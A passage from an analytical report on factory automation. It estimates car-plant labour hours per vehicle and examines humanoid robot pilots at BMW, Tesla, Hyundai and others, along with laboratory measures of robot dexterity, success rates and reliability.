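| Musk's five-second goal | 5 seconds | 6.3 million |
| Musk's ten-second target | 10 seconds | 3.2 million |
| Model Y in Shanghai | 33 seconds | 960,000 |
| Cybercab installed capacity | about 4 minutes | 125,000 |
| All Tesla vehicles except Models 3 and Y, third quarter of 2026 | about 19 minutes | 28,000 |

The last row also includes the Cybertruck pickup, so it is only an upper limit for the Cybercab. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, according to Meikuio's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). That count may leave out finished cars that were not yet registered or were in other states.

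Output may be low because Tesla cannot deploy the cars quickly, rather than because of the machines. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said in October that "we don't run every day because the line can run so fast" (Agent009, 2026, *Tesla Is Building Cybercabs Faster Than It Can Deploy Them*). A week earlier, he had told investors that the line could exceed its listed capacity. Tesla needs regulators' approval and places to operate the cars, and both have come slowly. It still wants more capacity, and plans to stop making Cybertrucks in Texas around mid-2027 to free up space.

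Slow deployment makes it hard to judge the line's uptime (the share of scheduled time in which the machines are working). When a line runs only on some days, technicians can repair and adjust it on the others, so even a good run is weak evidence. A month of full production would be much better evidence.

Staffing is even less clear. 李 reports in *特斯拉VP：五年内，自动驾驶和人形机器人将“彻底融入日常生活* that Moravy said in July that the line was more than 90% automated. He didn't say whether he meant 90% of the steps, the stations or the working time. Loynds reports that the Cybercab needs a fifth to a tenth as many final-assembly stations as the Model Y. This doesn't mean that 80% to 90% of the labour has gone, because much of the work done in the Model Y's final assembly is done earlier on the Cybercab, while the modules are still apart. None of these accounts gives the number of people on the line.

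A very short cycle time forces a factory to use less labour per car. The number of people at work equals the labour hours per car multiplied by the cars built per hour. A factory building one car every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, would need 14,400 people working at once if each car took 40 hours of labour. With 1,000 people, it could spend no more than about 2.8 hours of labour on each car.

Tesla has also automated some of the work after assembly. Moravy said that finished Tesla cars drive themselves from the line to the shipping area. On the way they cross a rough test track while microphones inside pick up rattles, and software sends a diagnosis to the engineers. This replaces human drivers and inspectors, though people presumably still do the repairs.

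### China's "dark" car plants

News reports and videos often present Chinese car plants as dark, or lights-out, factories. A common example is Xiaomi's Beijing car plant, which opened to build the SU7 and is separate from the company's phone factory. Xiaomi says the plant has more than 700 robots, can finish a car every 76 seconds and has fully automated its "key processes".

As with the phone factory, the last claim depends on which processes count as key. Casting, stamping and welding are the obvious candidates, and robots do most of that work in most modern plants. A plant could automate 100% of those processes and still have people fit the wiring, trim and seats.

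Xiaomi's shift schedule is better evidence of its car plant's need for workers than its automation percentages are. In June 2024, the company added a second shift to make more cars. A plant that could run without people could have increased production by running its machines for longer. Xiaomi's publicity for the plant doesn't include a headcount, so we can't work out how much labour its robots save.

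Some shops inside these plants may well run for long periods with almost no one on the floor, as FANUC's machining halls do, but that would not make a whole plant a lights-out factory.

### Labour hours per car

A better measure than the automation percentage is how much human work goes into each car:

*labour hours per car = employees × hours worked per employee per year ÷ cars built per year*

Tesla's Shanghai plant delivered about 947,000 cars in 2023 with roughly 20,000 employees. If each employee worked 2,000 hours that year, their labour totalled about 40 million hours, or 42 hours per car. The plant's capacity was still a little over 950,000 cars a year in late 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

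BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, built about 396,000 cars in 2024 with roughly 11,000 employees. Assuming each employee worked 2,000 hours that year, each car took about 56 hours of labour.

Tesla may well have no real lead. If its Shanghai employees worked 2,500 hours a year, which is plausible with overtime, its figure would rise to 53 hours. BMW also builds larger cars with more options at Spartanburg. Because these headcounts include engineers, managers and logistics staff, the figures based on them aren't comparable with the 19 hours at NUMMI, which covered a narrower set of tasks. Still, Shanghai and Spartanburg are both clearly far from eliminating human labour.

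Neither figure includes suppliers' labour. Other companies make most of the seats, glass, electronics, wiring harnesses and battery cells. A carmaker can therefore cut its own hours per car by buying a finished dashboard instead of assembling one, even if the total human work stays the same.

Probably more of the labour in a car is done outside the assembly plant than inside it. In the United States, parts makers employ nearly twice as many people as vehicle assembly plants do. If the same ratio applied to the Shanghai cars, each would take about 120 hours of labour, not counting the work of making the steel, plastics and chips.

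BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, provides another rough check because it makes many of its own parts, including batteries. It had about 970,000 employees at the end of 2024 and built about 4.3 million vehicles that year, or roughly 450 hours of work per vehicle. This figure is too high for carmaking alone, because it includes research staff and a large business that assembles phones and other electronics. Still, a workforce of nearly a million fits poorly with the image of Chinese factories without people.

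### GM grades its suppliers

GM has begun pushing its suppliers, whose workers are not included in its own labour figures, to automate. In March 2026 it started sending them a survey called the Overall Automation Maturity Index, according to Carscoops' *GM Is Grading Suppliers On How Many Workers They Swap For Robots* (2026). Suppliers score their own operations, from buying raw materials to delivering finished parts, and GM audits some of their plants.

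The scale has five levels: manual work, basic mechanisation, semi-automation, integrated automation and the "smart factory". GM's target is 4.5 out of 5. A plant that scored 5 would still have people, but they would supervise, plan and deal with exceptions, and do very little production work by hand.

GM says the policy is not a mandate and has no single deadline. Several supplier executives still believe they must work towards the target or risk losing future business. They also want to know who will pay for the machines and how GM will share the savings. Some think the policy will push automation into plants where it doesn't make sense.

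The 1989 survey found that the most automated car plant was far from the most efficient. A supplier could raise its automation score by buying robots that save little labour, while a small parts maker that changes products often may do better with a few people and simple tools. GM would learn more from labour hours per part and interventions per shift.

GM is also adding robots to its own plants. It recently installed about 50 FANUC collaborative robots at Factory Zero in Detroit, where more than 1,000 workers remain laid off. The United Auto Workers union is furious, though GM made the layoffs mainly because electric vehicles were selling slowly. Factory Zero was formerly Detroit-Hamtramck Assembly, which GM tried to automate with FANUC's help forty years ago.

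## Humanoid robots: what factory pilots show

The robots that carry Amazon's shelves and weld car bodies work in spaces that engineers arranged for them. Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid that step. A humanoid has two arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels, so in principle it could take over a person's workstation without changes to it. Carmakers are now testing the idea in pilots, which are trials run in a real workplace without production depending on them.

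### Should a factory robot look like a person?

Factories already have aisles, shelves, carts and handles that suit people. An ordinary industrial robot arm usually also needs safety fences, equipment that presents each part in the right position, and an engineer to program its movements. This expense is rarely worthwhile for a job that changes every few months or takes an hour a day. A humanoid could do one such job in the morning and another in the afternoon. Its maker could also sell the same model to thousands of customers, which should bring the price down.

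*F.03 Arrives at BMW*, by the Californian robot company Figure, describes a job in which the robot picks up thin parts with both hands, steps sideways to reach the right slot and then pulls a heavy cart along the floor. Figure argues that a fixed arm could not do all of this.

Many objections to humanoid robots concern their legs. Car plants have flat floors, so wheels can go almost anywhere a worker goes. A robot on two legs uses energy just to stay upright, and it may fall if it loses power. Switching a dangerous machine off is the usual way to make it safe, so the risk of falling makes these robots harder to use safely near people.

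GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, said hands are useful in factories but "it's not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops. GM is experimenting with collaborative robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told The New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

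Armstrong is probably right about any job that stays the same for years. If parts always have to move from one bench to the next, a sloping chute will move them for almost nothing. His objection is weaker for the small, varied jobs that people still do in car plants because no single one justifies a machine. A factory without people would have to automate those jobs too. But many of them, such as fitting a wiring harness, are difficult because of the handwork involved, so a human shape is not much help until the robot's hands are good enough.

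### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure signed an agreement with BMW in January 2024 to try its robots at the Spartanburg plant. The first trial lasted several weeks, according to Torka's BMW press release, *Successful test of humanoid robots at BMW Group Plant Spartanburg*. A much longer pilot with the same model, Figure 02, followed in 2025.

Figure 02 took over the job of loading sheet metal in the body shop. A worker normally takes the parts from a rack or bin and places them on a fixture that holds them for welding. Robot arms then weld the parts and pass them to the main line. The humanoid robot had to place three parts in each cycle, to within 5 millimetres.

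BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines, according to Torka in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*. Automated transport robots already brought almost all the material to the line. The humanoid therefore filled a gap between two other kinds of robot.

Fortune concluded that the BMW partnership was far more modest than Figure's videos and its chief executive, Brett Adcock, had suggested. In February 2025 Adcock wrote that BMW had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". A BMW spokesman told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at any given time, and that it was practising outside production hours. The work moved to live production sometime in March, still with one robot doing one task. BMW wouldn't discuss the discrepancy, and Figure didn't respond.

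Figure later retired the model and published its results in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which gives three performance targets and several totals.

| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | None |
| Accuracy | All three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles | None |
| Interventions | None per shift | None |
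| Running time | None given | More than 1,250 hours |
| Parts loaded | None given | More than 90,000 |
| Cars | None given | More than 30,000 BMW X3s |

At three parts per cycle, the robot handled 90,000 parts in 30,000 cycles, or one cycle per car. It ran for 1,250 hours, an average of 150 seconds per cycle. At 84 seconds per cycle, the job would have taken 700 hours.

Neither company explains the other 550 hours. The robot may have been slower than its target, or it may have lost time to failed attempts and repairs. If slowness accounts for all 550 hours, the robot worked at 56% of the required speed. It may also have spent much of the time waiting because the line had stopped or the welding cell did not yet need another set of parts, and the total could include practice runs. Depending on how much of the time was waiting or practice, the robot could have met its target in every production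 cycle or in hardly any.

BMW says the pilot lasted ten months, while Figure says 11. Both say the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, its 1,250 hours of running time equal 125 shifts, or 25 weeks, which fits Figure's reference to "six months of daily runtime". The robot apparently worked full shifts for only about half of the pilot.

The robot averaged 240 cycles per shift (30,000 cycles in 125 shifts), so even at the 99% accuracy target it would have made two or three mistakes per shift. People would have had to fix these unless the robot noticed and corrected them itself. Figure says every intervention it logged helped improve the next model, so people did have to step in, but it doesn't say how often.

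The forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to fit three directions of movement, a circuit board and moving cables into a small space without overheating. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from the next model, Figure 03. The company describes the hardware failures as minimal but doesn't give a number.

Few earlier humanoids had come close to 30,000 cycles of a real job, and BMW says that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than it had expected. But the robot did only about 0.04% of the work on those 30,000 cars. At Spartanburg's rough average of 56 hours of labour per car, they take about 1.7 million hours to build, and a person working at the target speed would have loaded the parts in about 700 hours. If even one technician had stayed with the robot whenever it was running, the pilot would have used more human labour than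 it saved.

### BMW's two pilots in 2026

BMW's next pilot with Figure will use the Figure 03 robot for logistics at Spartanburg (BMW Group, 2026). Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them into a trolley in the order the cars will need them. It then takes the trolley to a collection point. Another vehicle carries the parts to the assembly line, where people fit them.

Sorting these parts is harder than loading sheet metal because they can shift, turn or hide one another in the container, so a fixed series of movements would not work. Figure controls the robot's hands, arms, torso and feet together with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. BMW says this kind of sorting is common in car plants, so a robot that could do it well could be used for far more work than one that could only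 load a single welding fixture.

So far the robots aren't fast enough. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told The New York Times in August 2026 that they are "still slower than humans", though he said they were improving quickly. Neither he nor Figure gave a speed. In June, Figure called the work a "first demonstration".

BMW is testing a different design in Leipzig, Germany. AEON, made by the measurement-technology company Hexagon, has a human-like upper body but moves on wheels. BMW can attach different hands, grippers and scanning tools to it. After laboratory tests, BMW first tried the robot in the plant in December 2025 and planned another trial for April. dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) reported in June that the pilot itself had begun, in battery assembly and component manufacturing.

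The two pilots could help settle the argument about legs, but only if BMW gave both robots the same job. At the moment, a difference in their results might come from the hands, the software or the task. BMW is already preparing to use such robots more widely, according to Autohaus' *Einmal beibringen, überall können*. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), the president of Hexagon's robotics division discusses how to get from pilots to 1,000 working robots.

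### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has the largest plans for humanoid robots of any Western company. Its robot, Optimus, is meant to work first in Tesla's own factories and later in other companies' factories and in homes. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would build 10,000 of them that year. A year later, according to Electrek, he admitted that none were doing useful work.

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X at Fremont in May 2026 and converted their line to build Optimus. It announced in October that production had begun but called it an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

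*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information, which has the best available production figures. Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers hoped to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Most of the robots stayed with Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories worked under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on specific tasks that Tesla had programmed. Tesla plans to sell a different model, which has to meet stricter durability standards.

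Musk told investors in October that Optimus still had problems with its AI, electromechanical design and reliability, including how to keep a robot from wearing out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). An Optimus engineer said the hand was among the hardest parts and that some custom gears might not be reliable enough. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but also withstand constant wear, because robots, unlike people, can't heal.

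A robot's working life matters more than its price. Tesla says the cost of making an Optimus is approaching the expected cost of making a Cybercab, which sells from $29,990, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). An Optimus bought for $30,000 and run 20 hours a day would cost $50 per hour of work if it lasted a month, but less than $1.50 if it lasted three years, before any repairs, electricity or supervision.

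Tesla also needs many robots just to train the software. Customers' cars collect driving data for Tesla, but Optimus has no such fleet, so Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At 500 robots a week, the first 10,000 would take 20 weeks. Production could therefore rise sharply over the next year without any robots replacing factory workers.

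At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected Tesla to be building a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Deliveries to other companies should begin around the end of that year. According to 凤凰网, the first customers would use the robots for dangerous or repetitive factory work and for round-the-clock jobs. The Fremont line should eventually make a million robots a year, and Tesla has begun building a second, larger plant in Austin (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*). *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) notes that Musk gave no number of robots and that Tesla's own report gives a dash instead of a capacity for Optimus. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) points out that nearly everything Musk announced was a target.

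### Other makers, and the numbers they publish

Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, has one of the longest records of paid work. It has carried plastic bins at a Georgia warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx since 2024. The logistics company GXO runs the warehouse and pays for Digit as a service instead of buying it. Digit mostly takes bins from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins. If a person needs 20 seconds per bin, Digit replaced about 560 hours of human work, a little less than Figure 02 did at BMW.

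Mercedes is testing robots from Apptronik, a Texas company, for sorting and handling components. Some of its production workers have taught the robots by teleoperation, controlling them remotely while software recorded the movements. Mercedes has also invested in Apptronik, so it has a financial interest in the robots that an ordinary customer wouldn't have.

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas. In January 2026, Hyundai announced that Atlas would start sorting parts at its plant in Georgia in 2028 and assembling components by 2030. It also plans a factory that can build 30,000 robots a year. In the first stage, as in BMW's sorting pilot, people would still fit the parts.

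Hyundai's union in South Korea objected within weeks. It said no robot could enter a workplace without an agreement between the union and management. It argued that a company needs three workers to cover 24 hours, whereas a robot, once bought, needs only maintenance. By July, Carscoops was describing Boston Dynamics as the robot maker that Hyundai's "own workers went on strike to stop". Carmakers argue that humanoids will take repetitive jobs that are hard to fill and create skilled jobs maintaining the robots. Unions expect fewer workers overall. The dispute could delay the robots at Hyundai even if they work well, but it isn't evidence of how well they will work, since the union was reacting to the company's plans.

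Chinese companies have sold far more humanoids than American ones. One of them, Unitree, is best known for small, cheap models. Its G1 cost about $16,000 when it came out in 2024, and a simpler model followed in 2025 for about $6,000. Most of Unitree's humanoids have gone to laboratories, universities and people who want them for entertainment. They are too small and weak for most factory jobs.

UBTECH makes larger robots for industry and has tried them at plants belonging to BYD, Foxconn and others. Its 2025 sales averaged roughly $100,000 per full-size robot. An executive told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its latest model was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTECH hoped to reach 80% by 2027. A slow robot can still be useful if the work doesn't have to keep pace with a production line. A robot working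 at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

AgiBot, based in Shanghai, makes both legged and wheeled robots. For one of its first large factory orders, from a car-parts maker in 2025, it supplied a wheeled model to move boxes. The customer wanted a robot with arms that could move around, but apparently did not need it to have legs.

The numbers these companies publicise measure different things. A company can build a robot without selling it, sell it to someone who only studies it, or place it in a factory where it does no useful work.

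| Published number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Several hundred Optimus robots a week, August 2026 | Robots built, mostly for Tesla's own testing and training |
| 5,000 AgiBot robots by December 2025 | Robots built, including wheeled models and small ones for entertainment |
| More than 5,500 Unitree humanoids in 2025 | Robots delivered, mostly for research, education and entertainment |
| About 1,000 full-size UBTECH robots in 2025 | Robots sold, some to centres that record training data |
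| 30,000 loading cycles by Figure 02 in 2025 | Work in live production, on financial terms that neither company has disclosed |
| More than 100,000 bins moved by Digit | Work that a customer paid for |

The last two numbers are the most relevant to human labour, and they represent only about 1,300 hours of work, which one full-time worker does in about eight months. The total for all humanoids is certainly higher, since other companies have robots at work. But few of them publish enough to estimate it, so production counts could rise a hundredfold before anyone knew whether the hours worked had risen much.

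### From months to years

Car plants keep industrial robot arms for a decade or more. Figure 02 ran for 1,250 hours, which is less than eight weeks of continuous operation. Even a perfect record over that time would not have shown that the robot was reliable enough.

If a machine runs for *T* hours without a failure, and failures happen at random at a constant rate, a simple statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the average time between failures is at least *T*/3. For 1,250 hours, the length of the pilot at BMW, that is 417 hours. If each robot in a factory of 1,000 failed every 417 hours on average, there would be more than two breakdowns an hour. To be equally confident that a robot averages less than one failure in a year of continuous work, a company would need about 26,000 hours without a failure, 21 times as long as the pilot.

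If Tesla ran 500 robots for 20 hours a day, it would collect those 26,000 hours in less than three days. But the rule holds only if an old robot is no more likely to fail than a new one. Gears, cables and soft fingertips wear out, so three days with 500 new robots would show almost nothing about how they will work after three years.

Repair costs are hard to estimate from a pilot for a similar reason. The maker usually wants the trial to succeed, so it may send its own engineers, replace parts early and absorb the cost. A customer with 1,000 robots would need its own technicians and a stock of spare forearms. If each robot worked at human speed but needed an hour of repair for every ten hours it worked, a tenth of the original labour would remain, and most of it would be more skilled than the work the robots had taken over.

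The amount of remote help can be even harder to see. At a Tesla event in 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people controlled them from elsewhere. Remote operators could also take over when a factory robot got stuck, so a factory with no workers on the floor could still rely on human labour. An intervention count should include this help and, ideally, how many minutes it took.

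The main argument for a human shape is that one robot can do many jobs, and the BMW pilots have barely tested this. Figure 02 did one job for its whole time in production. The second job used a new robot and new software, and took months of preparation. BMW could test the idea more directly by moving the same robot to a different job every week and counting the hours engineers spend on each change.

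## Robot dexterity and reliability: what laboratory tests show

Companies that test humanoid robots in factories seldom publish how often the robots fail. Robot laboratories publish more, because they can repeat a task many times and count every attempt. Some now run these tests in homes and businesses too. Robots have quickly become better with their hands, but on most tasks they still fail too often to work unattended.

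### How a robot learns a task

A vision-language-action model learns movements from examples instead of following a program. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from pictures and text to recognise objects and understand instructions, and add a part that produces movements. π0.7, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, has a language model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an "action expert" with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

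The examples come mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands. Each recording gets an instruction, such as "fold the towel". Figure used about 500 hours of these recordings for its first Helix model, according to online notes titled *Helix*.

Training then adjusts the model until its commands resemble the person's. Suppose the camera shows an image *o*, the instruction is *l*, and the person responded with action *a*. The model predicts an action π(*o*, *l*), and in the simplest version training minimises the average of

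‖π(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖²

over all the recorded moments.

A well-known weakness of imitation is that a small error can put the gripper somewhere the person never put it. The model has no example to follow from there, so its next error is likely to be larger. For this reason, Figure discards slow and failed demonstrations but keeps those in which the operator corrected a mistake, according to its *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*.

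A network large enough to interpret a scene is usually too slow to control a hand, so Figure uses two. The larger one has seven billion parameters and updates its interpretation of the scene and the goal seven to nine times a second. The smaller one uses the latest update to send 200 movement commands a second, according to Figure's *Helix*. It therefore sends more than 20 commands per update and can react if an object moves between updates. A later version adds a third network, which adjusts balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

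A robot that only imitates human demonstrations will seldom do better than the demonstrators, who are slow because controlling a robot remotely is awkward. Reinforcement learning lets the robot improve through its own attempts. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a model trained with a version of this method. The robot tries a task repeatedly, and a second network learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. Training then favours the actions that brought it closer. People also take over when the robot is going wrong, and the model learns from their corrections. The company says this can double the number of tasks a robot completes per hour (The Robot Report, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*, 2025).

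### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published one of the largest tests so far of whether a robot can work in a place it has never seen. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its Figure 03 robots tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and had learned all three tasks elsewhere. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and its training data for the tasks did not include the toys, towels or bedding used there.

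Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or arrange both pillows and spread out the duvet. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot completed only part of the task or a person had to step in for safety. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) gives the number of successes.

| Task | Without human-behaviour data | With human-behaviour data |
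|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives 9% for the lower total, although its chart shows 35 successes in 420 attempts.

The human-behaviour data comes from Index, a collection of recordings of people at work and at home. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to 腾讯科技. At that rate, it adds 500 hours in less than 15 minutes, which is as much as the teleoperated data used to train the first Helix. If robots can learn from recordings of people, a shortage of teleoperated data matters much less.

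Index might have shown a smaller advantage over an ordinary competitor, because the model without Index started from random numbers, whereas most robot models, including Figure's previous one, Helix 02, start from a network already trained on pictures and text. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 new homes as Helix 02 had done at a single site where Figure had collected training data, and needed half as much task data. This is probably the more important result, because it suggests that a customer might not have to retrain the robot for every new building.

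Others in the field dispute that Helix 2.5 generalises at all, as 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports. The two sides may partly disagree about what "generalise" means. Figure changed the homes and the objects but not the tasks, so the test does not show whether Helix 2.5 could do a fourth chore without new demonstrations. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports Figure's own caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

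The robots were also slow at some tasks. In Figure's video, folding four towels took more than five minutes, while tidying a room took about a minute and a half, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). When the robot failed to pick up the last object, it tried again from another angle without help.

### Laundry, parcels and car parts

Physical Intelligence has tested its models with companies that already sell robots. In one trial, a robot folded laundry at a commercial cleaner's and ran without help 92% of the time. In another, a robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports both results.

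If the laundry robot needed a person for the other 8% of the time, it would need about five minutes of help an hour. One remote helper could look after a dozen such robots, but only if no two ever needed help at once. One of the company's partners says, in an account published by Physical Intelligence, that newer models have meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other firms train its latest models on their own data. Its paper *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the routine they follow: collect demonstrations, train the model, try it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. After four days of this, a robot made by the start-up Almond could remove the rough edges from spacers used in the robot itself. Almond eventually wants its robot to build copies of itself, but removing rough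 edges is one small step in making one part. In Utah, a wheel loader with nobody in the cab scooped up material and tipped it into a dump truck.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its newest robot model on 10 November 2026, less than four months after the previous one. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The laboratory tested it on more than 200 tasks. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These gains are relative, so a 100% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 80%.

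The new model improved much more on some tasks. The earlier model never managed to close the lid of a toolbox, and the new one did so 93% of the time. Success rates rose from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from zero to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. On a Mercedes production line, the new model succeeded 96% of the time at handling car parts, which still means one failure in every 25 attempts.

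### Comparing laboratories

In each of these tests a company, sometimes with its partners, evaluated its own model on tasks it had chosen. Comparing the models with one another, or with a person, requires giving them all the same test.

Positronic Robotics developed the Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL), a benchmark that measures how many items a robot moves per hour and how long it runs before it fails or needs help. A factory owner would want to know both, but many research papers leave them out. The company ran four models on the same robot arm with the same two-finger gripper. An operator put objects in one container, and the robot moved them one at a time into another. The operator didn't know which model was in control, and each model did the task hundreds of times, according to *Introducing PhAIL*.

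By April 2026 the best of the four had reached 5% of human throughput, and the average time between human assists was about four minutes, according to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026). These are poor results for one of the simplest tasks in a warehouse. They understate what robots can do, however, because PhAIL tested models that anyone can download. Companies often keep their best models private and may spend months adapting one to a customer's work. The packing robot's 165 items an hour shows how much that can help, though its hardware and task were different.

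Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, also criticises laboratories for often measuring success with fewer than 25 attempts per condition and rarely reporting how uncertain the result is. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Figure's 420 attempts give a margin of about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because attempts in the same home are similar.

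RoboArena, another leaderboard, relies on volunteers who compare two models at a time. It now marks models with too few comparisons, and one of those was competing for first place, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

### What a 99% success rate means

Figure's targets for its robots at BMW were more than 99% accuracy and 84 seconds per cycle. A robot that succeeds in 99% of cycles fails once every 100 cycles on average, or about every 2.3 hours at that pace.

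| Success rate per cycle | Average time between failures | Failures in a ten-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 35 minutes | 17 |
| 99% | 2.3 hours | 4.3 |
| 99.9% | 23 hours | 0.43 |
| 99.99% | 233 hours | 0.04 |

Small failure rates compound over a long task. If a robot completes each step with probability *p* and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. With 99% success at each step, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

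For the toy-tidying test, the same formula gives about a 94% chance of success with each toy, based on a 40% chance of clearing all 14 and assuming every toy was equally difficult. Without the human-behaviour data, the figure was about 81%. The data therefore cut the failures per toy by around two-thirds, which made success at the whole task eight times as common. Another improvement of that size would raise the success rate to 98% per toy and 75% for the whole room. Success rates on long tasks can thus rise very quickly once individual steps are fairly reliable. But to clear the room 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.93% of the toys.

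Recovery can matter more than the success rate of a single attempt. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time, but always notices when it has failed and can try up to three times, would fail all three attempts once in 8,000 cycles (0.05³). At 84 seconds a cycle, it would run for about 187 hours between failures, 80 times as long as a robot that succeeds 99% of the time and never tries again. Real robots gain less from retries, since a bent part that causes the first attempt to fail may well cause the second to fail too. Each retry also takes time that a production line may not have.

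A robot can recover only from failures it detects. Someone can pick up a bracket if the robot drops it and stops, but the robot may instead put the bracket in crooked and carry on. The welding robots may then weld it in place, and the error may go unnoticed until the doors don't fit. In Amazon's stowing trial, about two-thirds of the failures caused only delays.

How much reliability a factory needs depends on whether people are nearby. If a person takes five minutes to deal with each failure, a robot with 99% success needs less than 4% of that person's time, so one technician could look after more than 20 robots. If the factory runs lights-out from Friday evening to Monday morning, the robot would go through about 2,570 cycles in those 60 hours. To have a 90% chance of completing them all without help, it would need to succeed, after any retries, in about 99.996% of cycles. A laboratory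 would need to run roughly 75,000 cycles without a failure to be confident of that rate.

### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in 2025 that today's humanoids will not learn human dexterity however much data of the current kind they get, because dexterity depends on touch. The skin of the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for pressure, vibration and stretching. Someone lifting a wet glass feels it start to slip and grips harder before the movement is visible. Robots learn mostly from video and joint positions, which leave out what the fingers feel.

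Damon Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but doubts that industry needs one that does. His first piece of evidence is that people teleoperating simple grippers can do a wide range of light household and tabletop work, mostly by sight. If a person can do a task through the robot, the robot's body is good enough and it lacks only the software.

He also points to people who manage without normal hands. People with numb fingertips become clumsy but can still pick up and hold things. Some people who have lost an arm use a split hook, two rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes, to farm, weld and do construction work.

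Finally, Binder argues that factories can change the work to suit machines. A machine doesn't have to hold a screwdriver, because engineers can mount the bit directly on its arm. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning. Equipment designers can add pins that guide parts into place and connectors that a machine can plug in. Binder still expects a few per cent of tasks to remain hard to automate, mainly routing cables and other flexible parts, and working by feel where neither a person nor a camera can see.

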